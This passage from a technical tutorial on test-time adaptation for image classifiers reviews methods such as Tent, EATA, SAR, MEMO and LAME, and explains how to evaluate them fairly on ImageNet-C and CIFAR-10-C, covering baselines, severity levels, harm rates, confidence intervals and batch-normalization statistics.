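Tent's CIFAR results in the same paper are offline and at level 5 only, so they are not directly comparable with the 44.0%. In *Tempora*, "offline" means that the method has unlimited time for each batch, not that it updates on the test set first.

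### Choosing which images to learn from: EATA and SAR

Tent learns from every image, including those on which the network is close to guessing. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, tested this by adapting a ResNet-50 on subsets of the images with Gaussian noise at level 3. Low-entropy images contributed most of the improvement, and adding very high-entropy ones made the result worse. Their method, EATA, adds two filters and a penalty to Tent.

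**The entropy threshold.** EATA ignores any image whose prediction entropy H is above E₀ = 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes, and gives each remaining image a weight of exp(E₀ − H). For ImageNet the threshold is 2.76, the entropy of an even split over about 16 classes. The frog prediction, with an entropy of 0.33, passes with a weight of about 11, while the one spread over 20 classes does not pass. Quite uncertain predictions can still pass, such as an even split over 15 classes, which gets a weight just above 1. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 0.92, so an even split over two classes passes and one over three does not.

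EATA's **redundancy filter** skips images whose predicted probabilities are too similar to those of images it has recently learned from. The filter keeps a moving average, m, of the probabilities predicted for the images it learned from. With each new batch, m becomes 0.1 times the batch's average plus 0.9 times the old m. An image passes only if the cosine similarity between its own probabilities and m is below 0.05 (0.4 on CIFAR-10). If m were even over the 1,000 classes, a fully confident "tree frog" prediction would have a similarity of 0.03 and the image would pass. If tree frogs had twice their even share of m, the similarity would be 0.06 and EATA would skip the image.

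**The penalty.** The full loss for an image that passes is

exp(E₀ − H) · H + λ · Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is one of the scales or shifts, θᵢ⁰ is its value in the source model, and λ (2,000 on ImageNet) sets the strength of the penalty. The importance ωᵢ is larger for parameters that matter more on clean images. EATA estimates it once, before adaptation starts, by running 2,000 unlabelled clean images through the source model, treating the model's predictions as labels, and averaging the squared gradient of the loss for each parameter.

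Niu and colleagues separated the effects of the two filters on Gaussian noise at level 5.

| Version | Error | Images that produce a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| With the entropy threshold and weights | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| With the redundancy filter as well | 65.0% | 19,121 |

Most of the gain comes from the entropy rule, and the redundancy filter mainly saves computation. The penalty is meant to protect accuracy on clean images, which falls when Tent adapts to a corruption. It uses 2,000 clean images, extra data that the strict definition of fully test-time adaptation does not allow. ETA, Niu and colleagues' name for EATA without the penalty, needs no clean images, so it is the fairer comparison for a method that has none.

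SAR aims to prevent the trivial solution in which the network gives every image the same class. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, observed this in a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which normalizes each image separately and so doesn't depend on the batch. Under Gaussian noise at level 5, the gradients suddenly grew very large and then shrank almost to zero. By then the network was giving nearly all images the same class. At level 3, the gradients stayed stable.

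Filtering by gradient size would be the obvious response, but the normal size varies between networks and corruptions. SAR uses EATA's entropy threshold instead, without the weights, because it removes some of the images with large gradients. The rest of the method is meant to limit the damage from those that get through. For the images that pass, the update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy at the current parameters Θ.
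2. Take a trial step uphill to Θ + ε, where ε = ρ · g / ‖g‖ and ρ = 0.05.
3. Compute the gradient again at this point.
4. Go back to Θ and take the real step downhill, using the second gradient.

The trial step approximates the highest entropy within a distance ρ of the current parameters, and the real step lowers that value. A short move raises the entropy sharply in a narrow valley of the loss surface but barely changes it in a flat one, so SAR favours flat regions, where one bad gradient does less harm.

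SAR's recovery rule restores the source parameters when the model shows signs of collapse, rather than on a fixed schedule. SAR keeps a moving average of the prediction entropy on the images it learns from, and resets when this average drops below 0.2. An entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a prediction of 95% for one class and 5% for another.

Niu and colleagues added the components one at a time and tested them at severity level 5 with the images in class order, a hard case for methods that learn from their own predictions. The table shows mean accuracy.

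| Version | ResNet-50, group normalization | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy steps alone | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the entropy threshold | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the trial step as well | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With the recovery rule as well | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The recovery rule made no difference to the ResNet's average. It added 3.7 points to the transformer's average, all from snow, which rose from 19.7% to 49.1%, and frost, which rose from 22.1% to 48.3%. A component like this protects against collapse, so an evaluation in which nothing collapses will not show its value.

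SAR also freezes the last layers of the network. Niu and colleagues designed it for networks with group or layer normalization and reported no SAR results for the usual ResNet-50 with BN layers. Published SAR and Tent results may therefore come from different source models.

### One image at a time: MEMO

MEMO gets around the single-image problem by making a batch out of one image. It produces 64 altered copies of the frog photograph with AugMix, an augmentation method that avoids operations similar to the ImageNet-C corruptions. It then averages the predictions,

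p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆₄) / 64

and takes one gradient step on all of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of p̄. The adapted network classifies the original photograph, after which MEMO restores the source weights.

MEMO's objective rewards agreement between the copies as well as confidence, because it uses the entropy of the average prediction p̄ rather than the average of the separate entropies. Suppose there are only two copies, and the network is certain that one shows a frog and the other a lizard. Each prediction has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is also 0. But p̄ is an even split, with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. All copies can still agree on the wrong class, and the reset keeps such a mistake from affecting the next image. In preliminary runs without resets, Zhang and colleagues found that MEMO tended to end up predicting the same label for every image.

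MEMO's results show why the source model is not enough as a baseline. MEMO lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.9%. By default, it also blends a little of each image's own statistics into the BN layers, and that step alone lowers the mCE to 71.4%. The copies and the gradient step therefore account for only 1.5 points of the 6.8-point drop. On RVT*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness, the mCE is 49.4% for the source model, 48.0% with the blended statistics and 40.6% with MEMO, so the gradient step lowers it by another 7.4 points.

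Averaging the predictions over the copies without changing the network raised ResNet-50's mCE slightly, to 77.9%. This baseline is called test-time augmentation. Zhang and colleagues and the EATA paper both abbreviate it as "TTA" in their tables, which readers could easily mistake for test-time adaptation.

### Methods that differ in kind

LAME leaves the classifier as it is and corrects its output. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, start from the assumption that images with similar features probably belong to the same class. Let q be the classifier's original probabilities, z the corrected ones, and w_ij a measure of how similar the features of images i and j are. LAME minimizes

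Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ w_ij (zᵢ · zⱼ)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the corrected probabilities move away from the original ones. The second rewards similar images for having similar predictions. To find the minimum, LAME repeats a simple update until the values settle:

new z_ik ∝ q_ik · exp(Σⱼ w_ij z_jk)

For example, suppose the classifier gives the noisy frog 0.45 for "frog" and 0.55 for "lizard". Another image in the batch has very similar features (w = 1) and a prediction of 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "lizard". After one update, the first image's values are proportional to 0.45 · e^0.9 = 1.11 and 0.55 · e^0.1 = 0.61, so the probability of "frog" rises to 0.65 and the predicted class changes from "lizard" to "frog".

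LAME uses no gradient steps and no second forward pass, and it carries nothing over to the next batch. But it can help an image only if the batch contains others of the same class. In a shuffled batch of 64 from ImageNet-C, an image has about a 6% chance of sharing its class with at least one other. Boudiaf and colleagues found no benefit on ordinary shuffled streams, where LAME was up to about half a point below the source model. Its gains came from streams in which images of the same class arrive together.

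DDA also leaves the classifier unchanged. It repairs the image instead, using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to make a corrupted photograph look more like the training data. In tests by Niu and colleagues for the SAR paper, DDA raised ResNet-50's mean accuracy at level 5 from 18.0% to 27.3%. Accuracy rose from 2.2% to 32.1% under Gaussian noise but fell from 24.4% to 17.2% under fog. Niu and colleagues attribute this difference to the diffusion model's training, which taught it to remove noise. Training that model requires source data.

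A recent method still takes gradient steps, but on a different set of parameters. Baek, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IMSE*, work with vision transformers, whose main components are linear layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

IMSE uses singular value decomposition to split a layer's weight matrix into parts. Each part maps one input direction v to one output direction u, and its singular value σ sets the strength. IMSE keeps the directions fixed and adapts only the singular values. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, it adapts 768 numbers instead of 589,824 weights.

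IMSE minimizes entropy with SAR's filter and trial step, and adds a diversity term. Baek and colleagues argue that entropy minimization can push a network toward features that all images in a batch share, such as the corruption itself, which don't help tell classes apart. IMSE therefore measures how much each part's response varies across the patches of the images in the batch, and rewards a larger standard deviation. On a vision transformer at level 5, mean accuracy was 51.0% without adaptation, 62.8% with Tent, 63.6% with SAR, 64.8% with EATA and 69.0% with IMSE. IMSE gains 18.0 points over the source model, but Tent alone gains 11.8. IMSE's 5.4-point gain over SAR, the most similar method, is a better estimate of what the new parameters and the diversity term add together.

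### The baselines and what each subtraction isolates

Every evaluation on a network with BN layers needs at least three baselines: the source model, BN adaptation alone, and Tent. The table compares EATA with these baselines, using ResNet-50 at level 5. The means are calculated from the errors that Niu and colleagues list for each of the 15 corruptions. The model is reset before each corruption unless otherwise noted in the table.

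| Comparison | Mean error | Fall in points | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model → BN adaptation | 82.0% → 66.5% | 15.5 | new means and variances |
| BN adaptation → Tent | 66.5% → 57.4% | 9.1 | entropy steps on γ and β |
| Tent → EATA without the penalty | 57.4% → 51.9% | 5.5 | choice and weighting of images |
| EATA without → with the penalty | 51.9% → 52.2% | −0.3 | staying close to the source weights |
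| Tent, reset after every batch → Tent | 69.4% → 57.4% | 12.0 | keeping updates from batch to batch |

EATA's error is 29.8 points lower than the source model's, but Tent alone accounts for 24.6 of those points. Comparing EATA only with the source model would make its own additions appear to contribute more than five times as much as they do. About a quarter of EATA's gain over Tent comes from one corruption, contrast, where the error drops from 74.9% to 55.7%.

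In the last row of the table, Tent with a reset after every batch does worse than BN adaptation, so a single gradient step doesn't help by itself here. Tent's benefit depends on accumulating many small steps, but harmful updates accumulate the same way. The comparison is slightly unequal because the version with resets predicts each batch after updating on it.

Subtracting one row from another isolates a component only if everything else is the same, which is probably not true of the BN row. Tent used batches of 64. The BN result seems to come from the settings of Zhang and colleagues, who gave BN adaptation 256 images at a time and mixed the new statistics equally with the stored ones. Niu and colleagues do not say so, but their errors on another dataset, ImageNet-R, match those of Zhang and colleagues to the decimal for BN adaptation, MEMO and both versions of Tent. With batches of 64 and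 no mixing, Press and colleagues measured an error of 68.5% for BN adaptation. With that figure, the new statistics account for 13.5 points and the entropy steps for 11.1, instead of 15.5 and 9.1.

An evaluator can avoid this by rerunning every baseline with the same batches, image order, resets and scoring as the new method. For example, if the new method keeps its updates within each condition, the evaluator would run Tent the same way. Wang and colleagues shuffled the images once and used that order for every method.

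Some methods need different baselines. Most vision transformers use layer normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each input, so BN adaptation has nothing to replace. On these models, Tent adjusts the layer normalization's scales and shifts, and its whole gain over the source model comes from the gradient steps. A method like MEMO needs test-time augmentation and single-image BN statistics as baselines, because it includes both. LAME corrects the unchanged classifier's predictions, so the source model is the right baseline.

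All rows must also share a source model, which is easy to get wrong when results come from earlier papers. In the comparison by Baek and colleagues, the row for T3A, a method that adjusts only the final classification step, may come from a different source model than the other rows. T3A's mean accuracy is 32.2%, 18.8 points below the 51.0% of the comparison's source model. But its accuracies on the 15 corruptions closely follow those of another vision transformer, the one Niu and colleagues used for SAR. That network has a mean accuracy of 29.9% without adaptation, and T3A's accuracy is equal or higher on every corruption. If the T3A row comes from that network, the method gained 2.3 points, and the apparent loss comes from comparing two source models.

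## Reading an accuracy gain level by level

In the earlier results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, BN adaptation raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% over all five severity levels in tests by Schneider and colleagues, and from 18.0% to 31.5% at level 5 in tests by Press and colleagues. The level 5 gain is larger in percentage points, but the gain over all levels is larger as a relative reduction in error.

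| Measure | All five levels | Level 5 only |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| New accuracy divided by old accuracy | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Relative error reduction | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Share of the accuracy lost to corruption that comes back | 31% | 23% |

The level 5 gain is larger by the first two measures and smaller by the last two. A ratio of accuracies makes a gain look large when the starting accuracy is low, because going from 2% to 4% doubles the accuracy but fixes only two images in a hundred. Relative error reduction has this effect when the starting accuracy is high, since going from 96% to 98% halves the errors. The same level 5 run is both a 75% improvement in accuracy and a 16.5% reduction in errors. Percentage points are the best default because they give the number of extra correct answers per 100 images and you can average them over conditions.

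The two runs also differ in batch size (50,000 images for the five-level result, 64 for level 5). When Schneider and colleagues used eight images at a time and blended their statistics with the stored ones, they got 48.6% accuracy, a gain of 9.4 points instead of 11.5. The difference in relative error reduction is small enough that batch size could explain it. Niu and colleagues list a level 5 error of 66.5% for BN adaptation, probably from larger batches. This is a relative reduction of 18.9%, the same as over all levels.

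The last row of the table compares the gain with the accuracy lost to corruption, but it may not be possible to recover all of that loss. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much is recoverable by adapting a ResNet-50 to each level 5 corruption using the correct labels. The model's mean accuracy rose from 18.0% to 65.0%. By that standard, 47 points were available and BN adaptation recovered 13.5 of them, or 29%. The estimate of what is recoverable is high because the model trained on the labels of the images it was scored on. Under brightness, for example, it reached 77.0%, slightly more than an ordinary ResNet-50 gets on clean images.

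### Gains by level on CIFAR-10-C

An average over levels can hide very different gains. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C separately, with 10,000 images in each. Their source model is a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers, which had trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. Every method started each condition from a fresh copy of this model and received the same batches of 200 images in the same order. Tent took one gradient step per batch. (Their version of EATA learned so little that its accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of BN adaptation on average.)

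| Level | Source model | BN adaptation | Tent | Tent's gain (points) | BN adaptation's share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 3.97 | 87% |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 7.78 | 90% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 12.63 | 92% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 17.15 | 92% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 24.93 | 93% |
| Mean | 73.46% | 85.63% | 86.75% | 13.29 | 92% |

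Tent's gain at level 5 is more than six times its gain at level 1. This is partly because the source model makes more errors at level 5, but Tent also removes a larger share of the errors at level 5 (57%) than at level 1 (30%).

On CIFAR-10-C, most of Tent's gain comes from the new BN statistics, and the entropy steps add only 0.50 points at level 1 and 1.86 at level 5. On ImageNet-C, the entropy steps contribute 9 to 11 of Tent's 24.6 points at level 5. One likely reason for the difference is that Tent takes only 50 steps on a CIFAR-10-C condition, with 200 images per batch, compared with 782 on a full ImageNet-C condition. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10-C could easily conclude that the entropy steps are hardly worth the extra computation.

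The gains also differ by type of corruption.

| Family | BN adaptation's gain (points) | Tent's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.94 | 27.95 |
| Blur | 14.40 | 15.42 |
| Digital | 7.26 | 8.37 |
| Weather | 4.55 | 5.10 |

Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, and they account for 42% of Tent's total gain. Without them, the average gain would be 9.6 points instead of 13.3. The largest gain Guha Majumdar and Saha highlight is under impulse noise at level 5, where Tent raised accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%. This was the hardest condition for the source model. They say gains on weather and digital corruptions are small because the source model is already fairly accurate on them, which leaves less to recover.

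### Where adaptation does harm

In a few conditions, adaptation made the model less accurate than the source model. The share of such conditions, called the harm rate, was 8.0% for Tent (6 of 75) and 9.3% for BN adaptation (7 of 75). Tent did worse than the source model under brightness at levels 1 to 3, and under fog, contrast and defocus blur at level 1. BN adaptation did worse in the same six conditions and under fog at level 2. The source model was already at least 90% accurate in all these conditions.

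The harm occurs mostly at mild severity levels. At level 1, Tent lowered accuracy under four of the 15 corruptions, a harm rate of 27%. At levels 4 and 5 the rate was zero, so testing only at level 5 would have shown no harm.

A harm rate doesn't show how large the losses are, because it counts a loss of 0.01 points and a loss of 10 points equally. Under brightness at level 1, Tent lost 1.14 points and BN adaptation lost 0.79, which are small losses next to a gain of 40 points under heavy impulse noise. Listing the harmed conditions with their losses is more informative.

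Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that under mild conditions there is almost no shift to correct. A batch of 200 images gives a noisier estimate of the mean and variance than the whole training set does, so replacing good stored statistics can only hurt accuracy. Entropy-minimization steps then sharpen predictions that were mostly right already, and can overshoot.

The conditions under which accuracy falls depend on the dataset and the method. In *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) used ImageNet-C to test a cautious form of BN adaptation that blends the statistics of a single image into the stored ones. At level 1 it also lowered accuracy under four of the 15 corruptions, but these were brightness, Gaussian noise, shot noise and JPEG compression, with losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points. Accuracy improved under fog, contrast and defocus blur.

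### Clean images as level zero

If adaptation can lower accuracy on mildly corrupted images, clean images should be an even harder test for it. ImageNet-C doesn't include any, so an evaluator has to run them separately.

Nado and colleagues found that BN adaptation slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images. On ImageNet-v2, a newer test set of similar undamaged photographs, accuracy fell from 62.02% to 58.32%. They had expected a loss because the stored statistics still describe such images well. Mummadi and colleagues adapted several networks to clean ImageNet images. Their own two methods, which keep learning from predictions that are already confident, lost 1.5 to 2.5 points. Tent lost less, which the researchers attribute to its objective. It produces very small gradients when the network is confident, as it usually is on clean images.

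Accuracy can also stay the same while the predicted probabilities get worse. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024), a vision transformer kept about the same accuracy when Tent, EATA and other methods adapted it to clean images, but its expected calibration error tended to rise. This error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin. A bin with 95% mean confidence and 80% accuracy, for example, has a gap of 15 points. Adaptation can therefore harm a system that acts on the probabilities even when top-1 accuracy doesn't change.

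"Clean accuracy after adaptation" can refer to two different experiments. In the tests above, the source model adapts directly to clean images, which measures how much accuracy it loses by adapting unnecessarily. In the other experiment, the model adapts to a corruption and then returns to clean images, which measures how much clean accuracy it lost by adapting to the corruption. The result of this second experiment depends on whether the model may adapt again once the clean images arrive. Niu and colleagues state that they allow this, so their clean accuracies differ from those of a model with frozen weights.

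### Reweighting the levels for a deployment

Averaging over the 75 conditions gives each level a weight of 20%. Few cameras produce that mix. Suppose that 70% of a camera's images resemble level 1, 20% resemble level 2 and 10% resemble level 3, with the 15 corruptions equally common at each level. Tent's expected gain on the CIFAR-10-C model is then

0.7 × 3.97 + 0.2 × 7.78 + 0.1 × 12.63 = 5.6 points

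instead of the 13.3 that equal weights give, or the 24.9 at level 5. BN adaptation's gain would be 5.0 points, so Tent's lead over it shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.6. At that size, the cost of the backward passes may decide which method to use.

Clean images lower the average gain further. If adaptation gains 5.6 points on corrupted images and loses 2 points on clean ones, the average gain is 5.6 · (1 − q) − 2q, where q is the share of images that are clean. The gain reaches zero at q = 0.74, so the source model would be slightly more accurate for a camera whose images are clean three-quarters of the time.

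This arithmetic assumes that the model processes each condition separately, as in the benchmark. If a batch mixes foggy, noisy and clean images, the BN statistics fit none of them exactly, and the measured gains may no longer apply.

### How much of a gain could be chance

Even with the right weights, a gain of half a point may be due to chance in the choice of test images. If a classifier has accuracy p on n independent images, the standard error of that accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. When p is near 50%, the margin is ±0.44 points with 50,000 images and ±1.39 points with 5,000. When p is 18%, the margins are ±0.34 and ±1.06 points.

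These margins apply to one accuracy. When two models classify the same photographs, many of their errors coincide, so the difference between them is more certain than the two separate margins suggest. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

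Suppose b is 400 and c is 350 with 5,000 images. The first model leads by 1.0 point with a margin of ±1.07, so the lead could be due to chance. With 50,000 images and the same proportions, the margin shrinks to ±0.34 and the lead is clear. Treating the two accuracies as coming from different photographs would give margins of about ±1.96 and ±0.62, almost twice as wide.

Averaging over many conditions reduces the sampling error by less than it would if all the images were independent. The 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C are corrupted versions of only 50,000 photographs, and a photograph that is hard to recognise in fog is probably hard to recognise in snow too. A suitable bootstrap therefore draws photographs at random with replacement, keeps all the corrupted versions of each one together, and recomputes the average gain. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of results from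 which to take the confidence interval.

**Variation between runs.** When a method keeps its updates, the first batches influence every later prediction, so one run is in some respects a single observation. Resampling images from a finished run does not show what would have happened with another image order. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of DeYO, another entropy-based method, on zoom blur at level 5, one image at a time, with only the random seed changed. The accuracies were 45.1%, 34.6%, 41.8%, 32.9% and 37.5%. The final entropies all lay between 0.241 and 0.249, too close together to pick out the good runs without labels.

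That is an unstable setting, and the variation is often much smaller. In the experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, which used batches of 64 and three seeds, the accuracy of one pass of Tent at level 5 varied by 0.3 points or less under 14 of the corruptions and by about one point under contrast. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* has a more extreme example of variation. Its method, POEM, scored 39.9% under Gaussian noise on a ResNet-50 with group normalization, with a standard error of 0.1 points over ten runs. Under fog it scored 35.6% with a standard error of 7.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between runs. That mean probably combines runs that worked with runs that collapsed, so a list of the ten accuracies would be more useful.

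*Tempora* compares nine methods with a single seed, so small differences in its ranking may come from the image order.

Guha Majumdar and Saha drew 75 conditions at random, with replacement, from their 75 and computed the mean gain, repeating this 10,000 times. One draw might include impulse noise at level 5 three times and leave out brightness at level 1. For Tent, the 95% interval for the mean gain runs from 10.28 to 16.29 points. The interval is wide because gains vary so much between conditions, with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

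Such an interval estimates how far the mean might move if someone built another benchmark by drawing conditions from the same population. That population is hard to define, because Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the 15 corruptions deliberately rather than sampling them. The 75 conditions are also not independent, since the five levels of one corruption are closely related. If one drew whole corruptions instead, each with all five levels, the differences between the four families alone would widen the interval by at least 40%, from ±3.0 points to about ±4.2. Neither interval accounts for a new source model, another image order or a kind of corruption that the benchmark lacks.

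They also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 75 differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. For every method, the p-value was below 10⁻¹². This is strong evidence that adaptation usually helps under these conditions, but not that it helps under any particular one.

### When two intervals overlap

The interval for BN adaptation's gain runs from 9.40 to 15.10 points and overlaps most of Tent's. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that the ranking of the methods is not firmly established. The overlap does not settle the ranking, though, because both intervals get most of their width from the same differences between corruptions and severities. Heavy impulse noise produces a huge gain for both methods, and mild brightness produces a small loss for both.

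Suppose method A gains 2, 12 and 40 points in three conditions and method B gains 1, 11 and 39. The intervals around their mean gains would overlap almost entirely, even though A is better by exactly one point in every condition. The right comparison is to subtract B's accuracy from A's in each condition and put an interval around the mean difference. The subtraction removes the source model's accuracy and most of the variation between conditions.

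On CIFAR-10-C, this comparison favours Tent. Its mean lead over BN adaptation is 1.12 points, and it leads on average at all five levels and in all four families. Its largest lead in any condition is 3.23 points, under impulse noise at level 5. If its largest deficit is no bigger than that, and the conditions are treated as independent, as in the original bootstrap, the standard error of the mean difference is at most 0.35 points. The 95% interval would then lie above 0.4 points, so Tent would be better on average over these 75 conditions, even though it does slightly more harm than BN adaptation under mild brightness.

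A more careful version would keep the levels of each corruption together and repeat the experiment with several image orders. An evaluator who saved the individual predictions could also compare the methods image by image. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not record data for individual images, so nobody can make this comparison with their results.

### Level 5 alone or all five levels

Many papers report only level 5. This is reasonable because the source model makes the most mistakes there, which makes differences between methods easier to detect. The next table shows this for two networks on ImageNet-C. The level 3 results for ResNet-50 are from *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024). Those for the other network, probably a vision transformer, are from *Dual-Path Adversarial Lifting for Domain Shift Correction in Online Test-time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced DPAL. The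 level 5 results are from Niu et al. and Baek et al. The results come from separate runs, so the comparison between levels is approximate.

| Network | Comparison | Difference at level 3 (points) | Difference at level 5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Tent over the source model | 19.5 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | EATA over Tent | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Vision transformer | Tent over the source model | 5.0 | 11.8 |
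| Vision transformer | DPAL over Tent | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The newer methods lead Tent by more than twice as much at level 5 as at level 3. Level 5 is therefore a sensitive test of whether a new component has any effect, but a lead there overstates the benefit under moderate corruption. Much of the change in EATA's lead comes from the contrast corruption, where it beats Tent by 19.2 points at level 5 and only 1.1 at level 3.

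Another reason to report level 5 is comparability. *Tempora* uses level 5 because earlier papers did, and Baek and colleagues can compare their method with a dozen others because all of them have level 5 results. A new paper that reported only a five-level average would lose those comparisons. But running all five levels includes level 5, so comparability doesn't justify leaving out the other levels.

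Running time is a weaker reason to test only level 5 than it may seem. *Tempora* reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 processes a batch of 64 in 38.67 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 15 level 5 conditions take about 8 minutes and all 75 conditions take about 38 minutes. Methods that take gradient steps are slower, and a method that processes 64 copies of every image is far slower, so the fivefold increase can matter for those methods, but it rarely should for BN adaptation or Tent on one network.

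The main argument against reporting only level 5 is that it is the least typical of real use. Few people would deploy a classifier that gets 82% of images wrong, and raising its accuracy from 18.0% to 31.5% still leaves it wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The gain that matters to most users is the one at milder levels, which is smaller and sometimes negative.

Few papers report ImageNet-C results for every severity level. Khurana and colleagues do so for a ResNet-50 and their method AugBN, which adapts to each image separately. AugBN blends statistics from the image and two altered copies of it into the stored statistics.

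| Level | Source model | AugBN | Gain (points) | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 63.6% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 54.8% | 2.6 | 5% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 46.3% | 3.4 | 6% |
| 4 | 30.9% | 35.0% | 4.1 | 6% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 25.0% | 4.5 | 6% |

AugBN's gain in points almost triples from level 1 to level 5, but its relative error reduction hardly changes after level 2. The larger gain at level 5 therefore mostly reflects the larger number of errors. On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, Tent's relative error reduction nearly doubled. Khurana and colleagues gave the stored statistics a weight of 0.95 at levels 1 and 2 and 0.9 at the higher levels. Because the level is unknown in deployment, the results at the mild levels are probably a little better than a deployed system would achieve.

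Their tables also show how a level-by-level report can expose a problem that wouldn't be visible in an average or a level 5 score. The single-image BN adaptation they use as a baseline gains 2.4 points at level 2, loses 0.2 at level 3 and gains 4.0 at level 4. Nothing about the corruptions suggests such a dip, so one of the runs may have used a different setting.

An evaluator who can't run all 75 conditions can use fewer images or fewer severity levels. Using 5,000 images per condition keeps every level, but Tent then takes 79 steps per condition instead of 782, which changes the gain. Running levels 1, 3 and 5 with all 50,000 images keeps all 782 steps and still covers mild, moderate and severe corruption. That takes 45 runs, and a 46th on the clean images measures any accuracy lost by adapting when there is no corruption.

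## Choosing batch size and the mix of classes in a batch

When a network takes its batch normalization (BN) statistics from the test batch, its prediction for an image depends on how many other images are in the batch and what they show. Across ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity level 5, Tent raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 42.6% when the images come in random order. When Niu and colleagues fed the images in class order, Tent lowered the accuracy to 2.1%. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the image order.

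### How many images the statistics need

Statistics from a few images are noisy. In the earlier example, a corruption moved a channel's mean from 0.2 to 0.8 and its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0. Suppose each image contributes one independent value, which is roughly true in the last layers. The standard error of the new mean is then 1/√n for n images, or 0.5 with four images and 0.125 with 64. With four images, the typical error is therefore almost as large as the 0.6 shift being corrected.

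Schneider and colleagues steady the estimate by blending it with the stored statistics. If μₛ and σₛ² come from training, and μₜ and σₜ² from the n test images, the layer uses

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

The stored statistics count as much as N test images. With N = 0, the layer uses only the test batch's statistics, and a very large N leaves the source model almost unchanged.

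With N = 16 and a single test image, the stored statistics get a weight of 16/17, or 94%, and the image gets 6%. With 64 test images, the stored statistics get 20% and the images get 80%. For the example channel, assume the batch statistics match the noisy statistics exactly. With one image, the blended mean is 0.24 and the blended standard deviation is 0.54, so the normalized values have a mean of 1.04, compared with 1.2 under the stored statistics. With 64 images, that mean falls to 0.13, close to the target of 0.

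Schneider and colleagues measured ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C for many combinations of n and N. Without adaptation it is 76.7%.

| Images per batch (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 64 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 512 | 62.4% | 62.3% | 61.9% |

Even a single image helps if it gets little weight, but giving it half the weight (N = 1) is far worse than not adapting. Without stored statistics (N = 0), adaptation needs about eight images to beat the source model. Most of the remaining improvement comes by 16 to 32 images, and the mCE settles at 62.2%.

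The best N depends on the size of the shift. For the mean alone, the expected squared error of the blend is

[N² (μₜ − μₛ)² + n σₜ²] / (N + n)²

The first term comes from keeping part of the old mean and the second from noise in the new one. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives N = σₜ² / (μₜ − μₛ)². For the example channel that is 1/0.36, or about 3. A mild corruption that moved the mean by only 0.1 and left the standard deviation at 0.5 would give N = 25. This fits with how Khurana and colleagues give the stored statistics more weight at levels 1 and 2. The formula is only a rough guide because it does not depend on n, while the best measured N rose from 16 for one image to 128 for 64 images.

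Schneider and colleagues chose N on the held-out corruptions. They suggest values from 8 to 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images, and N = 0 when 100 or more images are available. They report that a running average over past batches comes close to the result of using all 50,000 images, even when the images arrive one at a time. A result reported at batch size 1 can therefore use statistics from one image or from thousands. The running average is useful only while the corruption stays the same.

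### Larger batches mean fewer updates

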